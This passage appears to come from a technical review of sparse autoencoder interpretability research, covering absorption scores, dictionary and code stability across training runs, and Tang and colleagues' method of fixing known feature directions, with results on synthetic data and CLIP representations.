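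Averages over a dictionary can also vary less between training runs than its features do. Jin and colleagues got similar absorption scores from five BatchTopK runs, even though SAEs of this kind may share fewer than half of their features. We can therefore use such scores to study how a training method behaves without assuming that it found the right features.

Nelson and colleagues report that their own design, iSAE, has better stability and lower reconstruction error than a standard TopK SAE. One of its changes is to allow negative activations, so that a single feature can replace two that point in opposite directions. They also cite evidence that the archetypal SAE, whose directions must be weighted averages of real activations, learns more stable dictionaries. (There is some dispute about how unstable TopK SAEs are. Nelson and colleagues cite Song and colleagues, who consider their dictionaries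 stable.)

A stable dictionary doesn't guarantee that the same features activate. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different features, as the "red square" example illustrates. They therefore also measure whether the codes agree.

Stable codes can still be wrong. If every run absorbs "animal" into "whole dog", all the runs will have the same fault. Absorption even helps to meet the condition that no two features always occur together, because the two features involved never occur together. Nelson and colleagues accept that agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient for recovering true concepts.

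Tang and colleagues try to improve correctness directly by fixing some features to directions they already know. On their synthetic data, this raised the TopK SAE's recovery of the remaining concepts from 85% to 88%. On CLIP image representations, they used each class's average representation as a stand-in for its true direction, and recovery rose from zero to 24% with 30 known classes. The CLIP result is harder to interpret because class averages include whatever all the images have in common, so features fixed to some averages may already be close to the others.
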